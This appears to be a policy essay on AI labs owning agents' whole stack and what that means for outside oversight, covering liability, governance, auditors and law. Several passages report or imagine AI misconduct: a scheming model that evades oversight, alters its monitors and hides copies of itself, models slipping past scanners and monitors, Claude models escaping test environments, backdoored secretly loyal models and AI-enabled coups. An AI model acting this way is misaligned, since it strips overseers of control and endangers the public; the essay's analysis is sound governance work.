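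The effect on oversight was mixed. Anthropic can follow whole sessions of customers who moved to its own harness, Claude Code. But Axios also found users considering models that run on their own machines, where Anthropic can't see or stop anything. A lab that makes outside harnesses more expensive may therefore be able to monitor its ordinary customers more closely but no longer monitor some of the most independent ones.

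### Apple's privacy prompt

App Tracking Transparency, which Apple introduced in 2021, is a good example of a rule that was both protective and self-serving. It requires iPhone apps to ask permission before they track people across other companies' apps and websites. Many people were glad to be asked, and advertisers lost data they had been collecting with little resistance.

France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million over the system in March 2025. The authority accepted Apple's aim of protecting privacy but found its method neither necessary nor proportionate. Apple's prompt did not meet the legal requirements for consent, so publishers had to show a second request, and users had to agree to tracking twice even though they could refuse it once. This most hurt smaller publishers that depended on advertising data from other companies. Italy's authority reached a similar conclusion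 that December and fined Apple more than €98 million. France's authority did not order Apple to withdraw the prompt, which suggests that regulators can object to how a rule favors the company that wrote it while keeping the protection.

Apple's tracking prompt concerns data that crosses from one company to another, so a company that owns many services can combine its own data without triggering it. If a platform applied the same definition of tracking to agents, an outside harness would need permission to pass a user's purchases to a separate payment company, while a lab that owned the harness, browser and wallet could move the same information among all three without asking. The privacy rule would reward integration even if nobody had designed it to.

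### The case for agents that work only for the user

These disputes are about which companies' agents get access. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) argues that whom an agent works for matters more. It distinguishes a representative, such as a lawyer, who acts for one side, from a go-between who deals with both. A go-between may also put its own interests first and set the terms on which the two sides can meet. The paper argues that today's platforms do all of this, and that agents owned by platform companies will do it more effectively.

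An agent that handles someone's shopping, messages and reading would know that person far better than an advertising system does, and it could steer them individually. Once the user stopped comparing options, it might favor its owner's products or sellers who share revenue. Users would find it hard to leave an agent that had spent years learning their habits. The agent could also enforce its owner's rules in advance by refusing to do what the user asks. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the techniques labs use to align models can restrict what users can do, whether or not the rules are legitimate.

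They call the alternative an agent advocate, which would act only for its user and run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. They propose public access to computing power and capable models that platforms don't own, open standards that let agents from different makers work together, and competition rules that stop platforms from shutting these agents out. For instance, regulators might bar a platform from blocking agents that use its ordinary screens and buttons.

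Kapoor and colleagues consider several objections. People may simply prefer a platform's agent because it is more convenient and backed by better security staff. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an agent is loyal to its user. A company that builds advocates at first could later stop, under the same commercial pressure as everyone else. Advocates could also help criminals. They answer that society should move as far toward advocates as is feasible, subject to safety standards. They suggest credentials that link each agent to an accountable person or company, and clearinghouses that would check transactions for fraud and collusion.

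The argument is convincing about loyalty but incomplete about oversight. A perfectly loyal agent can still delete the wrong database or work for a thief. If the agent runs an open model on the user's own machine, as with OpenClaw, no lab can recall it. A ban on blocking agents would also stop websites from refusing dangerous ones. Kapoor and colleagues leave some room for refusal, since they would require platforms to provide special interfaces only to "appropriately authorized" agents. Much then depends on who authorizes the agents, because a platform that made the decision itself could recreate the problem.

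Access rules also don't necessarily help the agents that Kapoor and colleagues want. Perplexity's Assistant runs in the user's browser but gets its instructions from Perplexity. The companies that gain from the WhatsApp order include OpenAI, which is trying to become a platform itself. More competition is valuable because it lets users leave an agent that serves them badly, but the agents they can choose from may all put their owners first.

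### When does blame make an owner careful?

Supporters of integration have a good reply to much of this. A company that owns the whole stack can't blame the browser or the cloud provider when its agent does harm, so it has a strong reason to be careful. When each layer belongs to a different company, victims may struggle to show which one failed, and each company can hope that another will pay for the damage.

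A simple model shows when this works. Let *h* be the expected harm to other people that a precaution would prevent, and *a* the share of it that the owner expects to pay for through damages, fines or lost customers. Let *c* be what the precaution costs the owner, including lost sales, and *g* what the owner gains if the precaution also keeps out a rival. The owner will take the precaution if:

*a* × *h* + *g* > *c*

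Suppose a stricter check on the owner's own agent would cost $3 million and prevent $10 million of harm. There is no rival to exclude, so *g* is zero. If the owner expects to pay for 20% of the harm, the check saves it $2 million. That is less than the check costs, so the owner won't adopt it, even though it would prevent more than three times its cost in harm. The owner would adopt the check only if it expected to pay for more than 30% of the harm.

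Suppose a rival's agent poses a risk of $500,000 in harm. Blocking it would cost the platform owner $100,000 and bring in $2 million of extra business. The owner will block the agent even if the owner expects no blame for the harm, and even if the ban costs the rival's customers $5 million, because the owner doesn't count their loss. Greater liability would correct the first decision but not this one. Also holding the owner liable for what rivals' agents do on its platform would give it another reason to keep them out.

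The argument for integration therefore depends on *a*, which is probably highest for ordinary failures that hurt a paying customer. If a dot books the wrong flight, the customer will notice, complain and perhaps cancel. Even then, the companies can shift the cost. The launch of Visa's integration with OpenAI left open who would bear the loss from a mistaken purchase.

A company bears a much smaller share of the cost of harm when nobody can trace it. If an agent leaks someone's address and a criminal uses it a year later, the victim may never connect the two. The share is also low when the victims aren't customers, because they have no subscription to cancel. And a company can't pay more than it owns, so one worth $100 billion that caused a $1 trillion disaster would pay for at most a tenth of the damage.

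The company also has to be able to expect the penalty when it makes the decision. Facebook's $5 billion FTC fine was about 9% of its 2018 revenue and, according to the FTC, almost 20 times the largest previous privacy or data security penalty anywhere. Nobody at Facebook in 2012 could have expected a fine that large. The SEC's $100 million fine for misleading investors was less than a day's revenue. The Congressional Research Service's *Facebook's $5 Billion Privacy Settlement with the Federal Trade Commission* explains that the FTC settlement also resolved any claims that Facebook or its officers had violated the earlier order. The settlement imposed no personal penalty on the managers who had made the decisions.

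Reputation has a similar weakness. Facebook's share price fell in 2018 when the company disclosed the Cambridge Analytica incident, which it had known about for more than two years. Investors couldn't react until then, so the threat to Facebook's reputation gave it a reason to stay quiet as well as to prevent the next incident. Customers also need an alternative to switch to. More than 185 million people in the United States and Canada were using Facebook every day when it settled, and a person whose friends are all on one network can't easily punish it by leaving. Grok's owner responded to a public scandal less urgently than its critics wanted, even though it was clear who was responsible.

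When one lab owns the whole stack, it is easier to identify the company responsible but may be harder to prove what happened. In a divided stack, a customer's harness, a cloud provider and a bank might each hold part of the record. Someone suing an integrated lab may depend on the lab's own logs to show what the agent did and whether anyone at the lab had seen the problem before.

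## Who could misuse control of the whole stack?

A victim who must rely on the lab's own logs is in an even weaker position if someone at the lab caused the harm on purpose. Carelessness and commercial pressure explain most of what has gone wrong so far, but control of an agent's whole stack would also help someone who wanted power over other people.

Suppose a senator uses an integrated lab's agent to sort her mail, plan her travel and brief her before votes. Someone who controlled the stack could give her opponent a more capable agent, change her agent's instructions so that it ranked certain letters last, or read its logs to learn whom she was meeting. They would also have fewer people to deceive, because the browser, cloud and wallet would belong to the lab rather than to outside companies that might notice the misuse.

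The person who misuses control of the whole stack might be one of the lab's leaders, an employee secretly working for somebody else, or a government official with a legal order. The model could also misuse that control if it had goals that its developers didn't intend.

### Leaders and insiders

The lab's leaders could misuse the stack without having to break in. Models on sale refuse many harmful requests, but labs also experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, as *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, notes. Labs have good reasons to keep these models from the public, but this means selective access is already ordinary research practice, and outsiders depend on each company's own rules about who may use the unrestricted version.

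A lab can change how a released model behaves without retraining it, simply by editing its system prompt, the standing text placed before each user's request. Stix and colleagues cite reports that xAI's Grok 3 at one point had an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation," which an xAI engineer seemed to confirm. A skeptical chatbot user can search the web for whatever is missing, but may have no reason to do so if the lab also owns the browser and its agent chooses which pages to open.

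There is less evidence that leaders would use logs to spy on customers. But Uber's chief executive had his engineers hide tracking code from Apple's reviewers, so a leader's order can be enough to get engineers to hide what a product does from the people checking it. Engineers given such an order may object or tell a journalist, but a lab that uses agents for the work needs fewer engineers.

An insider might be an engineer whom a foreign intelligence service has bribed or blackmailed. Stix and colleagues suggest that a rogue employee could misuse an internal model or tamper with the training of the next one, leaving a backdoor (hidden behavior triggered by a particular signal) that later models inherit. In a divided stack, the engineer could alter the model but not the bank's spending limits or the customer's security software, either of which might stop the altered model from doing harm.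 In an integrated lab, one administrator's account might be able to change all three.

But a lab can own every layer without giving any employee access to all of them. For example, it can require two people to approve each change to the harness and deny the model team access to the payment system. Integration therefore increases the threat from leaders more than the threat from an insider, because leaders can overrule these precautions or fire the people who insist on them.

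### What a government could demand

A government can order a lab to hand over data that an insider would have to steal. If a person's agent, browser, cloud computer and wallet all come from one lab, a single secret order could give officials a record of that person's messages, movements and purchases. If the products came from different companies, officials would need several orders, and any of the companies could challenge the one it received. It is also easier to order one company than several to change or withdraw a product, as shown by the directive that ended access to Fable worldwide in one evening.

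However, a large lab can resist a government in ways that a small one can't. Anthropic could afford to fight the Pentagon in two courts, whereas a startup that depended on government contracts might have agreed to the terms. Large companies don't always resist, though, and Apple has complied with thousands of government removal demands. Splitting up the stack gives a government more companies to persuade, but each may be easier to persuade.

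### A model with goals of its own

Stix and colleagues use the word scheming for an AI system that covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. In their example, a lab gives a model the broad mission of improving AI research. The model cuts training costs to a third, so its developers give it more computing power and supervise it less. Ethics reviews and arguments over its objectives then slow it down. Each time it quietly gets around a rule and produces a good result, its training rewards it for doing so. It comes to seek resources and avoid oversight because both help with almost any goal. Eventually, it might alter the systems that monitor it or hide copies of itself.

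If the lab also uses the model to write code for its harness, monitors and cloud, the model may influence every check on its own behavior. A card network's fraud system offers protection because it runs on computers that the lab's model can't modify, but this protection is weaker if the card network buys its own agents from the same lab.

Models already have some of the necessary abilities. OpenAI's long-running model got around a scanner while trying to finish a task, and GPT-6 Astra got sabotage past monitors while following testers' instructions. Neither case shows a model with a lasting plan of its own, which is what would make the scenario catastrophic.

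### When the lab is the only customer

A lab has the most complete control over a model that only its own organization can use, which Stix and colleagues call internal deployment. Customers, app stores and payment companies never encounter an agent deployed this way, so they cannot refuse it.

They argue that a lab may make more money by putting its best model to work on AI research than by renting it out, especially if a release would also help its rivals. The lab then has less reason to make the model safe, because a failure inside the company doesn't drive customers away. Safeguards can also reduce what a model can do, so researchers will be tempted to loosen them. The work also requires access to code, computing power and perhaps the model's own weights, so the most capable agent in the world could have the most access and the fewest outside checks.

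Labs have held models back. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and it finished Voice Engine, a speech model, more than a year before making it public. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. These delays aren't evidence of bad intent. OpenAI used the time with Voice Engine partly for safety research, and many critics want labs to wait until they understand a model before releasing it.

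Stix and colleagues acknowledge that they found little public evidence about what happens inside labs, so much of their case describes what a lab could do. OpenAI monitors its own staff's agents, which weakens the claim that nobody governs internal deployment. But outsiders know about that monitoring, and the sandbox escape that preceded it, only because OpenAI chose to disclose them.

The most worrying part of the argument is that a lab could pull far ahead without anyone outside noticing. Stix and colleagues take an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, meaning that a year later the same performance requires a third as much computing power for training. They then suppose that internal AI researchers raise the yearly improvement to nine times. The time *t* that the lab needs for an ordinary year's progress is given by:

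9^*t* = 3, so *t* = 0.5 years

The lab is therefore improving its algorithms at twice the normal speed. After two years they would be 81 times as efficient as at the start, while someone extrapolating from the usual trend would expect 9 times. Because the gain comes from software, the lab might not need the new data centers and power supplies that outsiders watch for.

The calculation assumes that the faster pace continues smoothly, though research could slow if experiments need more computing power than the lab has. A cloud company that rented computers to the lab would also notice heavy use, even if it couldn't tell what the model was doing. But labs are pursuing this kind of acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who closely read Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that AI improving AI is the company's core business plan, and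 that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

A lab that sold only API access could do the same with its best model, without owning a browser, a phone or a payment system. The rest of the stack matters when somebody wants to use that model to affect the outside world, because an integrated lab already has agents in people's inboxes, browsers and bank accounts.

### From a secret lead to a coup

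Stix and colleagues imagine an executive who, with a few trusted researchers, has unrestricted access to the company's next model. The group might plan to seize power from the start, or begin with harmless uses and gradually move on to personal aims. A lab could also gain political power without planning to, if a government came to depend on its models for intelligence, military or cyber operations.

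In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain why advanced AI could make it easier to seize power. People who seize power have needed soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or reveal the plot. The report describes three ways around this obstacle. A head of state or military commander could replace those people with AI systems that obey only the leader. The head of an AI project could train a system to be secretly loyal to them, and it could pass its tests, enter service with an army and later act on their behalf. Or a few people could keep the most capable models for themselves and use them to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons better than their opponents could.

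The two reports share several premises, and some have much better support than others.

| Premise | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Labs use their best models privately before release | Strong: several known cases, lasting from months to more than a year |
| AI could let one lab pull far ahead unnoticed | Partial: labs are pursuing the speedup, but its size is uncertain |
| A model can pass tests while serving a hidden purpose | Partial: Astra could deceive testers who told it to |
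| A few people could use the best model without colleagues stopping them | Weak: most labs' internal access rules aren't public |
| Such a model would be enough to overcome a state | No direct evidence |

The argument depends heavily on its last premise. A government has armed forces, courts and many people who would resist, and a lab's leaders would still need to control something physical, such as autonomous weapons or the communications that soldiers depend on. A large lead over rival labs might also not last long. But the harm would be so great, and so hard to reverse, that even a small probability justifies some precautions.

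A model might refuse to help. Claude has refused requests from government users more than once, and a model with firm rules against illegal seizures of power would be a useful obstacle. But whoever controls training can weaken those rules, and a helpful-only version wouldn't have them. A coup would also be risky for the plotters. They would have to give an AI system enormous power while pushing aside the humans who could check it, which would give a model with hidden goals its best opportunity to act on them.

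A secret loyalty is easier to hide if one company supplies the model, the harness and the computers, because fewer outsiders have a reason to test the system. Davidson and his coauthors recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. This would help even if one provider were fully integrated, as long as the others could detect and resist what its systems did.

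### Who can overrule a lab's leaders?

Rules against misuse restrain a lab's leaders only if somebody can enforce the rules against them. Anthropic has described its governance arrangements in the most detail, because it had to before selling shares to the public in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. The trustees are meant to be independent and have no financial stake in the company. A single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors.

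*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the founders can give away nearly all of their ordinary stock without losing this power. If most of them can't agree on how to vote the special share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Amazon, Google and others hold a class of stock that normally has no vote.

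The trust chooses four of the seven directors. However, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing denies the trust any authority over strategy or day-to-day management, so the trustees can't order the company to switch off an agent. For one of the four seats, the board's nominating committee can also withhold approval of the trust's choice of director, or of a removal that doesn't allege misconduct, and send the decision to a vote of employees, according to TechCrunch's account, relayed by the Chinese site ifeng (2026).

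This leaves the trust free to fill three seats, the same number the founders normally fill, and the employees could decide the seventh. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The nominating committee includes Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and the chief executive's sister. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Nasdaq normally requires an independent committee but exempts "controlled" companies, and that Anthropic counts as one because of the trust's power over the board. Amodei can therefore take part in contesting the trust's choice, even though the trust is supposed to help oversee her.

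Outsiders can't check how durable the trust is. The trust agreement isn't public, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. In 2023, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, described a failsafe that let a large enough majority of stockholders amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The LessWrong post adds that under the charter in force in early October, the chief executive broke ties on the board. One of the trust's board seats was vacant, so the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have decided any three-to-three split among the six remaining directors, himself included.

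The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns only 26% of OpenAI but can appoint and remove every director, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Under OpenAI's safety framework, however, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, after advice from an internal group. The committee would therefore have to step in to stop an approved release. It is less clear whether the committee could stop OpenAI from using a model only internally, since that model might never come up for release.

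Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has tried to reduce this conflict of interest. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, can observe the business's board meetings but cannot vote.

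OpenAI's history shows why a board's formal authority may not be enough. In November 2023, the board used its legal power to fire Sam Altman. Employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. A later review found that the board acted because of a breakdown in trust, not a safety concern. Still, a board that tried to stop a dangerous project might meet the same resistance from employees and investors who stood to gain from it.

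Google and xAI have more conventional owners. Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, through shares with ten votes each. Elon Musk controls xAI. Founders with that much voting power can protect a cautious decision from impatient investors, but other shareholders can't outvote them.

At all of these companies, directors also have to learn about an abuse before they can act on it, and they usually depend on executives to tell them what an internal model can do and who has been using it. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose current members are the chief executive of Novartis and a former White House official. But a committee that meets occasionally could easily miss a few unusual requests to an internal model. An employee who saw the requests would be more likely to report them.

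### Would fewer, larger owners be safer?

Breaking up control has dangers too. A regulator with forty inspectors could station ten at each of four large labs, but it could do little to oversee thousands of small agent companies. The large labs would also have more to lose from a penalty and could afford better security. And a lab with few competitors would be under less pressure to release a model before it was ready.

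Small operators can together do a lot of damage. Suppose twenty of them each have a 2% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, while a single large lab has a 5% chance. On average, the small operators would cause 0.4 accidents a year and the large lab 0.05, so the large lab would be safer unless its accidents were more than eight times as harmful. A failure in an agent with hundreds of millions of users could easily be that much worse, and a deliberate seizure of power would be worse still.

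But having few labs doesn't require each lab to own its whole stack. *Horizontal and Vertical Integration*, an essay by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, distinguishes between competitors merging or cooperating (horizontal integration) and one company taking over other stages of production, such as its suppliers' work (vertical integration). Horizontal integration leaves fewer companies to race, while vertical integration leaves fewer that can object.

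The essay describes a hypothetical industry with one company at each of five stages: chips, operating systems, training data, base models and fine-tuning (further training for particular uses). No company has a competitor at its own stage, so there is little pressure to race. Any of the five could still slow the others down if it became alarmed, because the others could not switch to a competitor. If one company owned all five stages, there would be no race either, but everything would depend on that company's caution.

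This is a good answer to the claim that safety requires full integration, but the essay is about slowing AI development, not overseeing agents already in use. A chipmaker can withhold its next shipment, but it can't see an agent misreading an email. The imagined industry also has only one company at each stage. In practice, a lab that loses a cautious cloud provider can often hire another, so a refusal may have little effect on it. Monopolies at all five stages would prevent this, but they would give five companies a great deal of power over everyone else.

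A few large companies are easier to regulate, but this can also be dangerous. A government that can inspect four labs thoroughly can also pressure their four chief executives, and a leader who wanted loyal AI systems would have fewer people to win over. Concentration is safer when courts and voters can restrain the government.

Competition law mostly works against the essay's proposal. AI Impacts notes that the law usually opposes mergers between rivals but accepts vertical mergers, which makes sense when faster progress is good for everyone. Two leading labs that wanted to merge for the sake of caution would therefore probably face more opposition than a lab that bought a browser company. A lab that built its own browser, phone and wallet wouldn't need a merger.

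## Which outside checks can work on an integrated lab?

Competition law is unlikely to stop a lab from building more layers for itself, so outsiders need ways to check labs that already own most of the stack. Proposals range from hiring auditors to forbidding a lab to own certain layers. Four questions help to compare them: what the outsider sees, whether it can refuse or stop anything, who pays it, and whether the lab can withdraw its access.

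### Auditors under the White House accord

On September 29, 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control the accord asks for. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models, and an internal team that checks whether those controls work. An external auditor or evaluator should assess them independently. An independent board committee should receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

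The accord gave no dates, but in December the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, 2026, each company must form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The commitments are voluntary. Trump called them "morally binding," but the administration announced no way to enforce them, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

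An auditor can inspect much more than an app store can. Apple reviews a finished app, which for an agent may be little more than an interface to the lab's servers. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They may consult internal models, source code and training data, according to 钛媒体's *OpenAI引入四家独立机构开展AI安全评估*, a Chinese news brief. With enough access, an auditor could test unreleased models, read the system prompts of the lab's agents, and find out who may use a helpful-only version. Misuse by a lab's own leaders would probably leave traces in these internal systems, which customers, banks and app stores don't inspect.

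But the accord gives auditors no power to stop anything. They report to directors, who may do nothing. A lab could ignore its internal team too. Duball relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI disregarded staff concerns about model security months before one of its models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

The lab also decides how much the auditors see. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but that the pilot program appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling the accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. A lab that can narrow promised access before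 the work starts can probably narrow it again after an unwelcome finding.

Anthropic has gone further in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announces that a team from METR, a nonprofit, has begun to receive "employee-like access" and will publish the results of its risk assessments. Publication partly makes up for the lack of a veto, because customers and regulators can act on an unfavorable report even if the board doesn't. It also makes ending the arrangement more embarrassing for Anthropic.

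### Who pays the auditor?

The accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two labs could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. An auditor might examine only a few controls, or controls it had helped design, and customers might take its favorable report as an endorsement of the whole product. Desai's criticism is sound, though her company sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules on who qualifies.

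Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the lab or depend on it financially or operationally. One of its evaluators is the consulting firm Accenture, which announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to sell services built on Claude. Desai thinks an assessor should disclose this kind of commercial relationship before starting, though the relationship doesn't make Accenture's work unreliable. Nonfinancial ties worry people too. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long interest in AI risk.

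Some of the best evidence on auditors' pay comes from pollution control. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the state regulator to assign auditors to some factories at random and pay those auditors from a central fund. Inspectors rechecked some of their readings. Under the old system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories began to pollute less.

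The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the source of the money mattered by itself. Agent safety is also harder to check than a chimney reading, which inspectors could repeat, because two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about whether an agent is safe. Still, the six companies could copy the basic arrangement by paying into a common fund that chooses their auditors.

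Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that frontier systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Auditors can also miss short lapses, even if they visit every quarter. Suppose a lab loosens a safeguard for 10 days, and an auditor inspects the system on one random day in each 90-day quarter. The auditor has only an 11% chance of arriving during the lapse. If the lab had to log every change in a record that nobody could alter afterward, the auditor could find the lapse on any later visit.

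### What customers can do for themselves

Business customers could ask for a live log of their agents' actions, sent to a server they control, without waiting for an auditor. This would restore some of the visibility that security teams lost when Cowork's virtual machine blocked their software. If an agent acts every 10 seconds and the lab exports its log once a day, the average action is 12 hours old when the customer receives it, and the agent has taken another 4,320 actions since, compared with at most six if the log arrives within a minute.

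A copy outside the lab would also help a customer who later sued, because the lab couldn't edit it. However, the lab's harness writes the log, so the customer sees only what the lab chooses to record. The customer also buys this check as part of the product. A large customer can require live export in its contract, but a small one may lose the feature or have to pay extra for it.

Customers can block an agent's actions more effectively if they hold the credentials. A company could keep its database password secret and issue the agent a token that lets it read one table for an hour. The company would see each request for a new token and could refuse it without asking the lab. The lab might stop supporting such tokens, but then it couldn't reach the database at all.

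This is probably the strongest protection available to a customer, though it covers only the customer's own systems and can't recover data that the agent has already read. It also becomes less useful as the lab expands, because a customer who uses the lab's email, file storage and wallet has no separate password to withhold.

Publishing the sandbox code, as Anthropic has done for Claude Code, lets anyone look for flaws in it. But outsiders normally can't tell whether a lab's cloud computers run the published version. Apple has partly solved this problem for its Private Cloud Compute AI servers. An iPhone sends a request to one of these servers only if the server can prove cryptographically that its software appears in a public log. A lab could offer the same proof for the computers its agents use. This would show which code was running, but not whether the rules in it were wise or how the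 model would behave.

### Agents that identify themselves

A website can't refuse an agent that it mistakes for a person. To make its agents recognizable, a lab can sign their web requests with a secret cryptographic key, and websites can check the signature against a matching public key. OpenAI introduced such signatures for ChatGPT's agent in 2025. A hotel could use them to let dots search for rooms but not book, or to block dots after a run of false reservations. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure that other controls depend on.

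A signature shows who operates an agent, not whether an attacker has hijacked it. Criminals won't sign their requests, and a website that refused all unsigned traffic would turn away most human visitors. Perplexity's Assistant works through the user's own browser, so the site would also need the browser to reveal which clicks came from the agent.

Websites also have commercial interests, and a shop that can recognize every agent can block a rival's agents while admitting its own, as in the access disputes over Amazon and WhatsApp. An identifier tied permanently to one user would also let websites track that person across the internet. A better design might identify the lab and the session, so that the lab could trace a complaint to a customer without telling sites who the customer was.

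### Incident reports and outside researchers

Sometimes an outsider's best hope is to learn quickly about a failure. In October, the White House task force told labs to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). An Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications, a State Department spokesman said, and this prompted the task force's first action (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Mascellino reports that Anthropic has also disclosed four cases in which Claude models got out of test environments onto the internet and accessed other organizations' systems without permission.

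Those models left traces on computers that Anthropic didn't own, so somebody else could have noticed. If an agent misbehaved entirely within its lab's own browser, cloud and wallet, the lab's report might be the only warning. A reporting duty becomes more important as a lab integrates, but also harder to enforce. The government learns only about failures that the lab has detected and decided to count as incidents. A report doesn't itself stop an agent, though the government may then use other powers to do so.

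Labs may report fewer problems if every report brings punishment. Since the 1970s, American aviation has avoided this by letting pilots report mistakes confidentially to NASA and usually waiving the penalty for unintentional violations. That leniency would be harder to defend if an AI lab had ignored its own staff's warnings.

Outside researchers can look for problems the lab hasn't thought of, but the lab can close their accounts, and they may fear prosecution under anti-hacking laws. Protected access would prevent a lab from banning or suing researchers who followed agreed rules. For a cloud-based agent, the lab could supply test accounts with invented emails and play money, so researchers could attack the agent without harming anyone.

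The European Union's Digital Services Act is a precedent for letting someone other than the company decide which researchers get access. It requires very large online platforms and search engines to give data to researchers whom a national regulator has approved to study systemic risks. A platform can't cut off an approved researcher because it dislikes the results. The law wasn't written for agents, though, and giving researchers data is different from letting them probe an agent. Under a similar rule for agents, researchers still couldn't halt an agent, and they would need grants or universities to pay for their time.

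### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules, but many won't apply for another year or more. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the act, but most of its duties cover only high-risk systems. These are safety components of certain regulated products, or systems intended for eight areas that include education, employment and the administration of justice. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, while one that books flights would not.

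In June 2026, lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, for the eight areas and to August 2, 2028, for regulated products. The maker of a high-risk system will then have to design it so that people can oversee it. A deployer, meaning an organization that uses the system in its work, will have to assign competent overseers, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If an agent runs on the lab's cloud, the deployer may not control any logs. Someone who uses an agent for private purposes doesn't count as a deployer and has none of these duties.

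Human oversight may also achieve less than the law assumes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising automation gradually erodes the skills that supervision needs. It draws on a 1983 observation by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who called it an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. The paper's evidence includes studies of people who accepted wrong suggestions from AI systems and of developers who assumed that an agent would do exactly what its plan described. It recommends that employers rotate overseers and preserve their skills, and that developers add well-placed pauses and help people regain their understanding of what an agent is doing.

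An integrated lab controls most of what its customers' overseers can see. It could build the interface that Mitchell and colleagues want across every layer, but it could also give an employer who is legally required to supervise the agent a screen that shows little except an "approve" button.

The act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. These rules apply to a lab's model even if no customer uses it for a high-risk task. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that industry has too much discretion in such standards, and that dividing enforcement between national authorities and the EU's AI Office could delay intervention.

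Another European law, the Digital Markets Act, requires designated "gatekeepers" to give other companies free access to the same operating system and virtual assistant features that their own products use. The Commission issued its July instructions to Google about Android under this law. The duty covers only products that the Commission has designated, so a new operating system from OpenAI wouldn't automatically be covered. The law also helps competitors more than overseers, because it gives a rival assistant the right to read the screen but not to inspect Google's assistant.

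### American states and the Federal Trade Commission

Duball reports that the United States has no comparable federal law and that Trump opposes one. States have passed narrower rules, many about chatbots or automated decisions. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is the most relevant to integrated labs. Since January 2026, it has required large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is an imminent danger. They must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

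That last duty covers models that would otherwise face no outside check. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. Its penalties are small, however. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the $500 million in annual revenue that a developer must exceed to count as large. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither law lets a state official simply switch off an agent.

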